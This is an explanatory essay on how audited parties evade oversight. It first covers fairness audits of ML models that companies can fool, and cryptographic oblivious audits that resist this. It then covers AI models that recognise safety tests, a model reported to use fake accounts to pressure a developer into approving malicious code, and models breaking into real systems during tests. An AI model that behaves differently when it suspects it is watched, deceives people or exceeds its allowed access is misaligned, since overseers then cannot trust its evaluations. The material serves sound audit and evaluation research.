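Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests than they did on the road. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies the equivalent for a model, in which a company gives the auditor one set of answers and its users another. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair and whether they look like those of an honest model. The second check requires some prior idea of which models are plausible for the job.

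If the company knows which models the auditor finds plausible, it can always pass both the plausibility and fairness checks. At least one plausible model must be fair, because otherwise the auditor could declare the company unfair without asking any questions. The company can therefore find a model that is both plausible and fair, and answer the auditor's questions as that model would. An auditor who judges plausibility with a public dataset gives the company the information it needs to do this.

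The auditor can instead collect labelled cases and keep them secret. The company's answers then count as honest if they disagree with the labels by less than some threshold. A company that can't see the labels does best by changing as few of its real answers as it needs to appear fair. Existing tools for repairing unfair models already calculate these changes, so a company could cheat with the same software that would make its decisions fair for real customers.

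Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive the chance of catching such a company, assuming that every plausible model is equally likely. That chance depends on the number of questions and on r, the distance from the auditor's labels to the nearest fair set of answers, divided by the threshold. If the labels are perfectly fair, r is 0 and the auditor never catches the company, because making the answers fairer doesn't move them away from the labels. If r is 1, the auditor always catches it. The formula in the paper has a wrong sign and can give probabilities above 1. With the sign corrected, an r of 0.1 gives a detection rate of about 20% with 100 questions and 98% with 1,000.

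The experiments were less encouraging, and they used real models, which are not spread evenly over everything plausible. The models predicted employment from census records or recognised features in photographs of celebrities. A company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, nearly always the whole gap. When the researchers raised the number of questions from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a company could hide fell to zero in only one of four settings, recognising smiles. Honest models rarely get smiles wrong, so the auditor can set a strict threshold. In the other three settings, honest models make enough mistakes for false answers to pass as ordinary errors.

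The company's task is even easier if it chooses the audit sample. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) measured fairness by the ratio of the two groups' approval rates, as in the 80% rule. A supervisor with the full dataset ran seven statistical tests to check whether the sample was representative. The table shows, for four of the seven datasets, the highest ratio a company could present without failing any test.

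| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income (US survey) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no increase |

The company had to know which tests the supervisor would run, but Lafargue and colleagues consider that a reasonable assumption in law. They recommend that auditors require a large sample and choose it themselves where they can. Doubling the sample helped in every row, but two of the unfair models still reached 0.8.

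### Hiding which answers count

Companies can sometimes work out for themselves what a regulator is looking at. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used when they searched its public library of adverts for scams. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam adverts it found. The library looked cleaner to the regulators, and Meta avoided the expense of verifying its advertisers systematically.

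A company that knows the audit set can easily fake a passing result. Suppose an auditor sends a bank 1,000 applications, 500 from each of two groups, and allows the groups' approval rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points. The bank actually approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B. If it falsely reports approving another 100 members of B, B's rate rises to 60% and the bank passes. In general, the number of false answers needed is at least the amount by which the gap exceeds the limit, multiplied by the size of the smaller group. If B had only 100 members in the sample, 20 false answers would be enough.

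The 2026 paper proposes an oblivious audit, in which the company has to answer without knowing which answers the auditor will read:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a long list of cases, such as 100,000 applications.
2. The company decides every case and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which would expose any later change to the answers.
3. The auditor picks 1,000 cases at random and retrieves the answers with a technique called private information retrieval.
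4. The auditor calculates the gap from those 1,000 answers.

To retrieve an answer, the auditor sends an encrypted row of numbers with a 1 in that answer's position and 0s everywhere else. The company multiplies its table of answers by this row without decrypting it, and returns a result that only the auditor can decrypt. One retrieval from a one-gigabyte table takes about 0.12 seconds. The auditor learns only the answers it retrieves, so the company reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit.

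To shift 10% of the answers, the bank now has to falsify 10,000 of 100,000 instead of 100 of 1,000. Even then, it has only about a 50% chance of passing, because the gap in a random sample may be larger than the gap in the full list. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to hide about 5 more points, for a total of roughly 12,500 false answers.

Counting false answers exaggerates the benefit, though. The auditor detects them with check items, which are cases whose true answer it already knows, for example because someone has put the same application through the bank's public website. If the company falsifies a share s of its answers and the auditor has k check items, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

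1 − (1 − q × s)^k,

where q is the chance that a check item looks like any other case to the company. The formula contains the share of false answers but not their number. With 20 check items and q = 1, the auditor catches the bank 88% of the time whether it falsifies 100 of 1,000 answers or 10,000 of 100,000. The safety margin raises the share to 12.5% and the detection rate to 93%, which is a real but modest gain.

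In the paper's experiments, a company tries to hide half of its gap and the auditor has 50 check items. The table shows the chance of detection in three of the seven settings.

| Dataset and groups | Company knows the audit set | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit default, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The apparent doubling at the lower rates depends on how the paper models the cheating company. Its theorem gives a number of false answers sufficient to pass with high probability, but a company may pass with fewer. In all seven settings, the theorem's safety margin was larger than the allowed gap. In the calculation, the company therefore erases its entire gap in the oblivious audit but only half of it in the ordinary one, which doubles the share of false answers. A company willing to risk failing would falsify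 fewer answers and be harder to catch.

Detection was very unlikely in the hate speech data because the gap was under 1 point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the list, so a few false answers were enough to hide it. Godinot and colleagues recommend large lists with enough members of every group. They acknowledge that a company still knows the full list and can behave differently towards anyone who isn't on it. An auditor could avoid sharing a list by running the model on encrypted questions, but this is still slow and often requires changes to the model.

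### Tests that a model recognises

Developers of the most capable language models use safety tests to help decide whether a model is risky enough to need stronger precautions. Such a model may recognise a test from its contents and behave differently, even if nobody programmed it to cheat, as Volkswagen's engineers did with their cars. If the test cases don't look like ordinary work, keeping secret which answers count doesn't help, and q in the formula above is close to zero.

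AI models now commonly recognize that they may be being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends.

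A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic's audits looked for cases where the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or of whether it makes the model look safer or less safe.

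Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no dangerous behaviour. If the model behaves the same outside tests, the 95% upper limit on its rate of dangerous behaviour is about 0.3%. If it suspects it is being tested in 960 of the 1,000 cases and behaves better whenever it does, only the other 40 cases are informative, and the limit rises to about 7%. Those 40 may also be unusual in some way that kept the model from suspecting anything.

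A model that believes it is in a test can also behave worse, because it may assume that nobody will get hurt. During a British security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. It used fake accounts to pressure a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

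Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a developer could otherwise explain away almost any bad result.

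Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. Anthropic doesn't try to stop its models from noticing tests. According to cheema, it instructs them to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test, and tells them they are free to voice the suspicion. If that instruction worked perfectly, recognizing a test would be harmless. One limitation of Anthropic's safety case, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), is that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes. The safety case also relies on other claims, including that monitoring and other safeguards would probably mitigate harm from misaligned models.

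### Letting outsiders in

The developer usually decides what an outside reviewer can see. The nonprofit evaluator METR published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, with different levels of access. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

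Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if the same methods would also have produced it for a more dangerous model.

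Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not look for evidence that the company had left out. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but allowed publication without redactions. METR changed only minor wording and points of method in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR had much more access for two reviews, published in November, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Access to the company's data let METR question both Anthropic's argument and whether the threshold had been met.

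According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern, especially in a report about how to speed up AI research, but the public has to take METR's word for much of the evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on that pilot states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

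Two developers made such access more regular in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

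An evaluator inside the company can look at records of a model's behavior in everyday use, which is closer to measuring a car's emissions on the road. But the developer still helps set the terms, because these evaluators work under agreements with the companies they assess. Volkswagen, by contrast, had to accept its monitor as part of a criminal settlement.

Gathering material for outside evaluators can also uncover incidents that a developer's own search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the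 search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.
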